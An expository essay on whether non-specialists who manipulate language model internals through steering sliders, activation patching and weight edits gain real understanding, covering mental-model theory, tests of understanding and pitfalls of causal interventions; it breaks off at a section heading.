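# Does Hands-On Tinkering with Model Internals Produce Real Understanding of AI Systems?

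## What users can change inside a model, and how their understanding is tested

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long arithmetic formula that computes which word is likely to come next in a text. Most users see only what goes in and what comes out, not the model's internals. These are its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, the numbers computed afresh for each input. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, change these numbers to see what happens to the text. Newer tools let people do the same with sliders and drag-and-drop grids, without writing code, and some of the people who build these tools hope that users will learn from them how the network works. If they are right, people who have changed a model's internals should predict, explain and diagnose its behaviour better than people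 who have only read about the model, watched it or used it.

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing assistant with controls of this kind. Suppose a user asks it for a short, urgent message calling teammates to a meeting about a crashed production system. The assistant shows a draft beside sliders for urgency, formality and directness. The user drags "formality" to the right, waits about fifteen seconds, and gets a stiffer draft with the altered words highlighted. Dragging the slider back removes the stiffness. After a few minutes the user can reliably get the tone they want, and concludes that they know how the model produces tone.

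The user knows that whatever the slider controls affects tone, but cannot be sure that it controls anything inside the model. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders, and the software wrote the slider values into the prompt, where the model processed them like any other instruction. DimSteer's sliders alter activations instead, but users of both systems see the same thing when they move a slider, which is that the tone changes.

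### How a language model computes its next word

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool for altering a model's internal state and explains to its users how the model processes text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vector step by step, partly through attention, which brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions but never from later ones. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation.

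After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of a hundred tokens takes a hundred runs, all with the same weights. Tone is a pattern across many of these choices, so DimSteer has to reapply its push at every new token.

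### What the user does and sees

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) uses a common method to compute this vector, which is to take the model's average activations when it shows some behaviour and subtract its average activations when it shows the opposite. The researchers scaled the vector and added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, without changing the weights.

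DimSteer uses the same recipe when a user types in a trait of their own. Its ready-made sliders come about differently. For each prompt the software generates 30 completions, records the activations at layer 21, and looks for the directions along which the completions vary most. A second language model then compares texts from the two ends of each direction and proposes a one- or two-word label. So the word "formality" on the slider is a guess about what a direction does, and Mallavarapu and Gu call such a control an "interface hypothesis". With *h* for the activation, *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on for directions of length one, and *α*₁, *α*₂ and so on for the slider positions, the new activation is

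*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ (*α*₁*v*₁ + *α*₂*v*₂ + …)

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of the original activation. Each slider runs from −1.5 to +1.5. At either extreme, then, the push is half as long again as the activation it modifies.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the network computed on another input. In PatchLens, the user enters two unfinished sentences that differ only in the landmark, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the same sentence with "Colosseum" in place of "Eiffel Tower". Each sentence gets a grid with a row for every token and a column for every layer. The user drags one cell from the first grid onto the second at the same layer. A third grid then shows the altered run, in which the predicted city has changed from Rome to Paris.

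The words in those cells come from the logit lens, which does not change the model. It applies the network's final conversion step to an activation from an intermediate layer and displays the result as a ranked list of tokens. When the user clicks on the layer-20 cell at "Tower", the list ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a highly ranked token, and that information the network uses may never reach the top of the list.

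Feature controls work like steering sliders, but their directions come from a different source. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers associate with a concept. To find features, they often train an additional network, called a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The user picks an entry with a readable name, turns it up or sets it to zero, and compares the outputs. Mallavarapu and Gu see this as a way to get more localised controls, though it requires training the dictionary and deciding which entries matter for the task.

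Users can also edit a model's weights. A user might select an association, such as the city where the Colosseum stands, and type in a replacement. The software then computes a change to the weights that makes the new answer more likely. The result looks much like that of a patch, but the edit persists. Steering ends when the user returns the slider to the centre, whereas an edited weight is used in every later run, on every prompt, until someone reverses the edit. To find out what an edit did, users therefore also have to try prompts unrelated to the Colosseum.

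### A small steering example

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how a slider can do more than its label promises. Let the activation be (2, 1). Suppose that later layers respond to it through two weighted sums, or readouts. The "politeness" readout has weights (−1, 1), and the "length" readout has weights (0.5, 0.5). Before any steering,

- politeness = (−1 × 2) + (1 × 1) = −1
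- length = (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) = 1.5

The user now moves a slider labelled "politeness", and the software adds 3 times the vector (0, 1). The activation becomes (2, 4), and

- politeness = (−1 × 2) + (1 × 4) = 2
- length = (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 4) = 3

The text becomes more polite, as the user wanted, but it also becomes longer, which the user didn't ask for. This happens because the length readout gives the second number a weight of 0.5, so increasing that number by 3 raises length by 1.5, whatever the slider is called.

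A different direction would have avoided this: adding 1.5 times (−1, 1) to the original activation gives (0.5, 2.5), where politeness is again 2 and length is still 1.5. A user who does not know the weights is more likely to reach for a second slider, perhaps one labelled "length" that moves only the first number. Subtracting 3 from that number turns (2, 4) into (−1, 4), which brings length back to 1.5 but raises politeness from 2 to 5. Each slider changes both properties, so someone could spend a long time adjusting them in turn without finding out why correcting one property changes the other.

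DimSteer's 16 study participants noticed a similar effect. When asked whether the text changed as they expected when they moved a slider, they gave a median rating of 5 out of 7, and nobody went below the midpoint of 4. When asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, they gave a median of 4.5, with answers from 3 to 7, which was not statistically distinguishable from neutral. Real networks are also more complicated than the toy, because their later layers do more than take weighted sums. According to *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), vectors that work individually often interfere with each other when simply added together, because the shift from one distorts the conditions under which the next has to work.

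### Functional and structural mental models

The slider user has acquired a mental model, an internal account of how a system works that a person uses to predict what it will do. In *Tell Me More?*, a study of people correcting a music recommender, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) distinguish between a functional mental model, which covers how to use a system, and a structural one, which covers how and why it works. They give the example that knowing how to use a computer does not enable someone to repair one that will not switch on.

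In the toy example, "right means more polite" is a functional model. Someone with a structural model would know that the slider adds a direction to an activation and that several readouts may respond to the same direction, but would not need to know every weight. Structural knowledge comes in degrees, so researchers who want to teach it in a study have to decide how much to include. Kulesza and colleagues gave one group a 15-minute tutorial on operating the recommender. The other group got the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on matters such as how the software judges two artists to be similar. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction for an AI writing assistant, with one video on how to use it and another that also explained how it works.

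A functional model can predict very well within the range of situations that produced it. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who believes that a computer remembers what they typed once they press "save". This belief leaves out nearly everything about computers, but it correctly predicts that switching off without saving will lose the work. Functional models become unreliable outside the situations that produced them, when something breaks or when the label on a control leaves out one of its effects.

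The same paper says an explanation can fall short in soundness or in completeness, a distinction that also applies to slider labels. An explanation is sound to the extent that what it contains is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. The toy label "politeness" is sound, since the slider does raise politeness, but seriously incomplete.

Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, cite the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's observation that people's mental models tend to be incomplete and unstable, with blurred boundaries and a preference for simple rules. They add that a mental model is hard to change once formed, even for people who know of evidence against it. A vivid experience with a slider in a hands-on tool might correct a false idea about language models, or it might teach a simple rule that later evidence fails to remove.

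### Five tests of understanding

Nobody can inspect a mental model directly, so researchers have to infer it from what people can do. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, argue for treating understanding as a set of abilities, among them assessing a system's outputs, predicting them, intervening on the system and explaining it. This approach is practical because researchers can score abilities. Five tests of this kind recur below. In all of them, the person has to commit to an answer before seeing the outcome, because someone who can still move a slider can read the answer off the screen.

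**Predicting outputs on new inputs.** Researchers call this forward simulation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) defines it as estimating an AI's prediction from the details of a case and any accompanying explanation. In the toy example, a user might learn the politeness slider on the activation (2, 1) and then be tested on a new prompt whose activation is (4, 1). The same push raises politeness from −3 to 0, so someone who learned only that the slider "makes it polite" will expect a more polite output than the model gives.

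Predicting a model's decisions well is, on its own, only weak evidence that a person has found the rule behind them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with coloured highlights over the regions that supposedly drove each decision. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Among the 51 who saw fully accurate highlights, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 correctly. When asked afterwards, only 12 of those 23 could name the feature that separated the classes; nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, since the shape of an abstract curve is hard to describe.

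**Predicting the effect of a change not yet made.** Existing studies usually test this by altering the input. *Rules or Weights?* has people change an attribute of a case to flip the AI's decision, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether people can predict a language model's answers to altered versions of a question. People who have worked with internals could instead be asked to predict the effect of changing an activation. For example, if the software adds 2 to the first number in the toy model, politeness will fall by 2 and length will rise by 1. A user who has only moved the politeness slider can't work that out. This test comes closest to what hands-on tools might be expected to teach, although what a successful intervention proves about the network is a separate question.

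**Diagnosing a failure** means finding the cause of a wrong or unwanted output. If the steered message is too long, the right diagnosis is that the politeness direction also feeds the length readout, not that the model is wordy. Many studies test something easier. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and co-authors, 2025) reports an experiment in which 271 people worked with software that recommends restaurants to groups. Its error-detection questions asked only whether a given recommendation was correct. Spotting an error is the first step of a diagnosis, but a person can do it without any idea of what went wrong.

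**Transferring the lesson to another model or task.** Transfer means applying the lesson to a different network, or to a different task on the same network. New curves of the familiar type, as in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, don't count. Transfer can be hard even within one tool. DimSteer works out its sliders separately for each prompt, so the "formality" slider may stand for one direction when the prompt is a celebratory announcement and another when it is a crash alert. Users will seldom be able to reuse the particular numbers they have learned. They should still understand that one direction can affect several properties at once, and a transfer test ought to check for this.

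*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) counts a grasp of a system's limits and boundary conditions as part of a good mental model. It also matters whether people know the limits of their own knowledge. Calibration is how closely their confidence matches some measured standard, which varies between studies and so has to be stated each time. Kulesza and colleagues included confidence in their comprehension score. They gave each of six multiple-choice answers +1 if it was right or −1 if it was wrong, then multiplied that by the person's confidence from 1 to 4, so totals ranged from −24 to +24. The score rightly penalises confident errors, but it also gives someone who answers all six questions correctly with the lowest confidence only 6 points. It therefore mixes knowledge with confidence and cannot replace a separate comparison of the two.

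Scores on these tests may differ, and adding them together can hide the differences. Waterschoot, Tintarev and their co-authors gave each participant two questions on prediction, two on altered cases and two on error detection. Textual and graphical explanations made no difference to the combined score, but after a later look at the data, the researchers concluded that the tasks should be analyzed separately.

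### Why control and self-ratings are not among the tests

The list leaves out successful control, even though Speith and colleagues include intervening among their abilities. Their definition of intervening mostly justifies the omission, because it requires a person to reason backwards from the outcome they want to the change that would produce it. Whoever labelled a slider "politeness" has already done that reasoning, so the user only needs to read the label, move the handle and stop when the text looks right. Success would be good evidence of understanding if the labels were removed and the user had to say in advance which direction to push and what else would change, but that would be the same as the second test.

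The DimSteer results support the same conclusion. Participants finished a task in 3.2 minutes on average with the sliders and 5.7 minutes with ordinary written instructions, and they reported much less effort with the sliders. They rated their own success at a median of 6 out of 7 under both conditions, so people can evidently get the text they want without touching the internals. With the sliders they made a median of 4.5 adjustments per task, and 13 of the 16 used the display that highlights changes, which gave them ample opportunity to correct the text by trial and error. They also gave a favourable rating to "the text changed in the way I expected", but only after they had seen the text. These measures suit Mallavarapu and Gu's purpose, which was to study effort and writing control, but a test of understanding would need participants to state their expectations before seeing the result.

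Self-rated understanding fails as a test because people can report understanding an AI while performing little better than chance. Baer and colleagues shifted the highlights for some participants so that only 55% of the highlighted region covered the part of the curve that mattered. Average accuracy in that group was 52.5%, against 50% for guessing, yet 37% of its members agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With accurate highlights, accuracy was 69% and agreement 59%. Averaged over all the conditions, no self-rating item correlated with accuracy at more than 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlations reached 0.43 when the highlights were fully accurate, so self-ratings are somewhat informative, but mostly when the AI's highlights are reliable and people least need a warning. Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with another teaching tool and found that the two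 groups rated their understanding almost equally, at 3.45 and 3.30 out of 5, but answered 57% and 67% of the questions correctly. Self-ratings are still useful in the fifth test, where researchers can compare them with the scored answers.

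## What one manipulation can and cannot show about a network

Changing an activation with a slider or a patch can show that later layers use it, which recording it cannot. Suppose a researcher records activations and finds one that always differs between sentences about Paris and sentences about Rome. Later layers may or may not use that difference to choose the next word, and the recordings look the same either way. If changing the activation changes the output, later layers must use it, because a change to a number that no later layer uses cannot affect the output.

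In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a toy network that takes in a number *x*, computes three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals *x*. Setting the first hidden value to 1,000 doesn't change the output, though anyone who inspected that value might conclude that it matters because it is a perfect copy of the input. They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A direction in one layer clearly distinguished between two orders of names in a sentence, but patching along that direction had no effect on the model's answer.

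*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits activation patching with "definitive causal claims", in contrast to the logit lens, which finds only correlations. The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation supports a narrower claim. For Woodward, roughly, one thing causes another if, in at least some circumstances, intervening on the first alone would change the second. Neural networks suit this idea unusually well because, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out, researchers know every connection in a network, can set any value, and can read all the others. On Woodward's account, an intervention that alters the output proves that the changed quantity can make a difference, while one that has no effect proves much less. Neither result settles how the network will respond in other circumstances.

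### When either of two causes is enough

Suppose a network outputs 1 if *a* + *b* is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. On one prompt, *a* and *b* are both 1. A user sets *a* to 0 and the output stays at 1, so *a* looks irrelevant. On another prompt, both are 0. The user sets *a* to 1 and the output changes to 1, so *a* looks decisive. Both observations are correct, but either conclusion about *a* would be wrong, because its effect depends on *b*.

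| *a* | *b* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A user who has only the first prompt can still find out how the network uses *a* and *b*. Setting *b* alone to 0 also changes nothing, but setting both to 0 turns the output off, so either one can keep it on without the other. However, all four rows also fit a different rule, in which the output is 1 if the larger of the two values is at least 1. To tell the rules apart, the user needs to try values between 0 and 1. For example, the user can hold *b* at 0.5 and raise *a* from 0. The output turns on when *a* reaches 0.5 if the network adds the values, but only when *a* reaches 1 if it takes the larger.

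The four rows also show how much the effect of each cause depends on the other. Subtracting the output with only *a* on and the output with only *b* on from the output with both on, then adding the output with neither on, gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The result would be 0 if each cause contributed separately.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the same kind of example to explain why the direction of a patch matters. If either of two components is enough to produce a behavior, disrupting one in a working run has no effect, but restoring one in a disrupted run does. If the network needs both, disrupting one has an effect and restoring one does not. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), Aaron Mueller warned that researchers who rely on such tests will systematically miss causes that duplicate one another.

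Later work measured the problem in a real network, GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had traced this ability to 26 of its 144 attention heads, the units that carry information between positions in the text. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested the heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, measuring the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. One head that copies the right name to the output looked minor when they disrupted it in a normal run, because the gap fell by only 0.294. When they restored the same head in a run on a prompt with no repeated name, the gap rose by 2.575, more than for any other head. The difference, −2.281, corresponds to the −1 in the toy example.

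Backup heads are easy to miss for a similar reason. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by how much removing each one affected the output, then checked where eight known backups fell in the ranking. The ranking scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every backup ranks above every other head. Ranking heads by how much their effects grew after the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94. In experiments by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, one backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when they disabled the main heads. But three other heads labeled as backups had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were disabled, so the label does not describe all of them well.

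### What happens after a deletion

Researchers often delete, or "ablate", a component by replacing its output with zeros or with its output on another prompt. If the rest of the network compensates for the loss, the damage to the final answer understates what the component did. McGrath and colleagues examined this in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They disabled one layer at a time and measured how strongly each remaining layer pushed for the word that the intact model favoured. After they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often pushed harder, and some late layers that normally push against the favoured word pushed less. At the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of the loss, so the word's final score reflected less than a third of it.

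This became known as self-repair, and researchers have disputed its cause since. Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect noisy and traced part of it to a step that rescales activations. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that "repair" is the wrong description. They gave four models pairs of true and false statements and found, in each model, one or two neurons that carried just over half of its preference for the right verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value for one statement to the value for its opposite, rather than deleting the neurons. A backup that switches on after a loss should do nothing at first and then jump, but most of the later components responded linearly. Of the 81 that the neurons could influence, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those counteracted the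 neurons' signal even in the unmodified model.

On this view, the other components were already counteracting the neurons before the deletion, rather than starting to compensate afterwards. The straight lines predicted the responses at intermediate steps to within a median of 9% of each component's range. This is strong support, but it comes from one task and from components that the researchers chose because their weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity. The lines also held only within the range of values that ordinary statements produce. A single deletion could not have distinguished between the two explanations, because both predict that the answer will partly survive.

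### Directions that work without being used

Some interventions succeed for reasons unconnected with the network's normal operation, as in a toy network from Makelov and colleagues. It has three hidden values, and its output is twice the second plus the third. The input 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1), and the input 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that increases the first two values equally. The runs differ by 4 in the first value and not at all in the second, and the patch splits this difference between the two, adding 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch works by using a difference in the first value, which has no effect on the output, to change the second value, which is always 0 in normal use.

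They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They used training to find a direction in one part of layer 8 that would make the model behave as if the names had come in the opposite order. Patching along this direction reduced the gap between the right and wrong names by 46.7%, but patching that entire part of the layer, which contains the direction, *increased* the gap by 8%. When they removed the portion of the direction that later layers cannot read, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the model's main activation vector passed the same checks. Patching along it reduced the gap by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole vector and 127.5% without the portion that the relevant later heads cannot read. So the method can find directions that the model uses, but a strong effect on the output is not enough to identify them.

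Wu and others dispute the unused-paths interpretation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) have since offered a more general account in *Whose Effect Is It?*. On a set of movie reviews, they found that patching one learned direction moved a small model's verdict three times as far as replacing the whole review. They explain that the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. Training that rewards a larger effect will favour such parts. When they instead trained the direction to match the full input's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

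Users of PatchLens avoid this problem because they replace an entire activation at one position. Slider users depend on how someone else chose the directions. DimSteer bases its ready-made directions on how activations vary and doesn't select for large effects, which removes one source of inflated results. Its sliders may still move things the model doesn't normally use.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

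In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the natural assumption that to change a fact in a model, one should edit the weights where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. To locate a fact, they scrambled the name of its subject so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original activations around one layer at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Separately, they edited the weights at nine different layers to replace the fact with a false one.

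Hase and colleagues found that edits did not work best at the layers where restoration had the largest effect, as would be expected. At layer 6, where this kind of edit is usually made, the correlation between restoration effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location results raised that to 94.8%. Average editing scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues then designed an editing task that closely resembled the location test. On that task, the location and editing results agreed to some extent, but choosing a good layer and ignoring the location of the fact still worked better.

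Makelov and colleagues later connected this to their illusory directions. They approximated such edits by changing activations along a single direction. When they removed the part of the direction that does not affect later layers, the success score, where 1 is complete success, fell below 0.001. An edit can evidently create a new route to the answer in a layer that never held the old one. A user who successfully changes the Colosseum's location to "Paris" has learned very little about where in the network "Rome" came from.

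### Vivid effects and unusual states

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk for a day to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its Claude 3 Sonnet model in which engineers had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It steered conversations on almost any subject back to the bridge, and sometimes described itself as the bridge. The demonstration made it obvious that a direction inside a model can control what the model writes about. But it shows little about how the unmodified model answers a question about San Francisco, including how active the feature is and what else contributes to the answer. Similarly, in the example with *a* and *b*, fixing *a* at 10 turns the output on whatever *b* is, which hides both the threshold and the role of *b*.

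Anthropic's *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024) recounts that results like this one led the company to ask whether the same technique could reduce social bias, and it tested 29 features related to bias. According to the summary *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, steering sometimes had effects outside its target, though a "neutrality" feature reduced bias on nine dimensions without harming the quality of the text. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the overall result less favourably, saying that bias fell but performance worsened. Side effects of this kind are hard to see from a few outputs. For example, one prompt in the appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) is an unfinished sentence about asking a nurse a question. A user could check whether the completions call the nurse "he" or "she", but would learn nothing from them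 about, say, age bias.

Later studies suggest the problem is common. *SteeringSafety* (2025) uses the term "entanglement" for cases where an intervention on one safety behaviour changes others. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared models before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model for use. Before fine-tuning, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. Afterwards it mostly suppressed unrelated outputs, but the overall scores did not show the difference. Goyal and Daumé propose checking separately whether steering preserves general fluency, whether it leaves closely related behaviours unchanged, and whether those behaviours are still preserved when the inputs change.

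Steering may also put a model into a state that no prompt could produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that this almost always happens. There are at most countably many prompts, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves the activation off its point, and the probability that it lands exactly on another is zero. The proof covers vectors computed by the usual method of subtracting average activations. Even if someone designs a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, the match fails at the next.

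The theorem alone does not show how abnormal a steered state is, because even a push too small to change a single word would miss every point that a prompt can reach. Mishra and colleagues tested this more directly with a procedure that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. On three small models, it recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations. On steered activations it failed at the first token, where even the closest match was far off. The proof does not cover models that store their numbers in heavily rounded form, although a test on one such model gave the same result. The experiments leave open whether some prompt might come close enough to a steered state to produce similar behaviour. Until that is known, someone who has learned how a model behaves under steering cannot assume that it behaves the same way when prompted.

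### Several explanations for the same results

Even a large set of accurate experiments may fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that different algorithms could pass the same causal tests. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they are allowed to use arbitrarily complicated rules to map the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. Allowing only simple rules avoids this, but the conclusion then depends on an assumption about how the network encodes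 information.

If two explanations of a network predict all the same outputs, the choice between them doesn't matter for predicting outputs. It can matter for predicting the effect of an internal change or finding which part caused an error, because the two explanations may give different answers. Hands-on tools should help people pass tests of both skills.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much remains undecided when researchers change, or "patch", only one component at a time. Suppose the output is a cubic polynomial in two internal quantities, which has 10 coefficients. If the first quantity affects the second linearly, patching them one at a time fixes only 7 combinations of the coefficients, leaving 30% undetermined. With five quantities there are 56 coefficients, and patching one at a time fixes 16 combinations,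 leaving 71.4% undetermined. In 185 runs on three trained models, they found nothing that single patches missed completely. But in 171 of those runs, the kind of interaction they were looking for was more than ten times as visible when they patched both places at once.

Researchers can check these methods directly on a system whose workings are already known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, while it ran three video games, and removed its transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped one game but left the others running. Engineers know that none of the chip's transistors is specific to a game. They carry out small general operations that one program happened to need and another did not. The experiment correctly established what each removal did, but by the usual logic of such experiments,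 it also suggested that some transistors were for *Donkey Kong*, which is false.

Interpretability researchers now run similar checks on networks they compile from their own programs. These networks may be too easy a test. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 such networks and found that in 99 of them, components essentially never interacted in the way that causes trouble in GPT-2.

### Which repairs are within a user's reach

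Researchers can fix many of these faults with better experiments. They can sweep a value instead of deleting it, as Ahmad and colleagues did, compare a learned direction with the whole activation, or test whether an effect measured in one context holds in another. Kadu and colleagues ran this last test on pairs of heads in the circuit that completes the prompt with "Mary", using the four-way calculation from the table above. When they changed an earlier head, the effect of a later one typically shifted by only 2.62% of its usual size, although individual cases shifted more. The shifts were also small in a second experiment on 24 new prompts.

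That is encouraging, but it does not refute Vaidvanathan and colleagues' finding of large interactions in the same circuit. Kadu and colleagues fixed the later head's output themselves, so they did not test whether the earlier head changes that output. Patching results depend on the choice of prompts, how much of the network a patch replaces and how researchers score the output, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses, so a good result is good evidence about the particular setup tested.

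Casual users could adopt some of these repairs without any mathematics. In PatchLens, they could patch from the Eiffel Tower sentence into the Colosseum sentence and then do the reverse. They could also drag a cell that shouldn't matter, such as one at the word "The", and see whether it works just as well. In DimSteer, they could test two sliders by producing four drafts (one with neither slider, one with each alone and one with both) and counting the words in each. If the sliders affect length independently, the change with both will roughly equal the sum of their separate changes. The four drafts take about a minute to produce.

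Sweeping a slider is easy, and small movements are probably more informative than large ones. At the ends of a DimSteer slider, the push is larger than the activation itself, and we have no reason to expect patterns from ordinary text to hold there. Trying many prompts is harder than it looks, because the same DimSteer label may stand for a different direction on each prompt.

Other fixes are impossible for someone who has only the controls. Removing the part of a direction that later layers ignore requires access to the weights, and judging whether a state is unusual requires a large record of ordinary ones. Searching for backups is hard even for specialists, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and some backups may appear only when three or more heads are missing.

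## Experiments in which non-specialists change a language model's internal state

Lincroft and colleagues had 61 people with no formal background in AI use one of two browser tools and then answer questions about language models. PatchLens let users replace a model's activations, while Transformer Explainer showed how a model is built but didn't let users change activations. The PatchLens group got slightly fewer answers right, but the difference is too uncertain to show which tool taught more. The test also didn't have people predict the effect of replacing activations, which only PatchLens users had been able to practise.

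### What someone could learn from a patch

In the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum example, the user drags the layer-20 cell at "Tower" onto the layer-20 cell at "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", and the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome". This shows that changing the activation in that cell is enough to change the answer for these two sentences. Lincroft and colleagues point out that the patch does not show that the model holds the information only there, or that the same cell would matter for two other landmarks. Researchers would repeat the patch at many layers and positions, and with many pairs of sentences, before claiming either.

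A tutorial can point users to a cell that works, so getting "Paris" takes no understanding. But someone who knows how the network passes information along could predict the effect of dragging other cells. Dragging "The" will change nothing, because both sentences start with "The" and each position receives information only from earlier ones, so the two runs have the same activations there. Dragging the landmark's cell in the last layer will not change the answer either, because no attention step remains to carry the new information to the end of the sentence. Dragging the last-layer cell at "of" will produce "Paris", because the model converts that activation directly into its next word. That patch only copies the finished answer and doesn't show where it came from.

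PatchLens gives users some help with predictions like these. When they click on a cell, it highlights the region from which information could have reached it, which never includes later words. A user who has grasped this should be able to explain why "The" has no effect. Researchers could find out whether patching had taught people how information moves through the model by asking for such predictions before letting anyone drag a cell.

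### The workshop and the pilot

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a summer-school workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students worked in a coding notebook with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They had only the logit lens, so they could read activations but not change them.

Nine of the ten students who completed the workshop found signs of interesting behaviour in prompts they had written themselves. One was looking for gender stereotypes and typed a list that paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", ending in "pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student did not know how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this. The student was right to be unsure, because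 a single list of words can't distinguish a stereotype from a quirk of the list, and the logit lens can't show whether the model used "steward" for anything. Several students asked for a way to check whether the model uses what the lens displays, so Lincroft and colleagues added patching.

Most of the students reported that they understood text generation better afterwards. Their confidence in explaining it rose for some and fell for others, including those who had been most confident at the start. One student with a computer-science background reported understanding "a lot less" about how language models work. Lincroft and colleagues interpret the lower ratings as more accurate self-assessment, because the same students made competent observations. They may be right, but they did not score the students' knowledge, so they could not check this. People who start near the top of a scale also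 have more room to move down than up, so some of this pattern would probably have appeared whatever the workshop taught.

Ten philosophy students from a later year then spent two hours with the first complete version of PatchLens, which included patching, after a short introduction by an instructor. Nine filled in a standard usability questionnaire and gave the tool an average of 51.9 out of 100, where 68 is the usual benchmark for acceptable. Several could not remember the difference between the logit lens, which reads an activation, and patching, which changes one. Two others lost confidence in the tool after a bug produced misleading output for a prompt that ended with a stray space.

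The bug points to a wider difficulty with learning from patches. When patching a cell changes nothing, a researcher learns something about that cell, but Lincroft and colleagues observe that a beginner can't tell this result from a badly written prompt or a broken tool. They responded by moving the instructor's guidance into the software and checking every prompt in the guided activities in advance, so that learners' first experiments would give results they could interpret.

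### The comparison with Transformer Explainer

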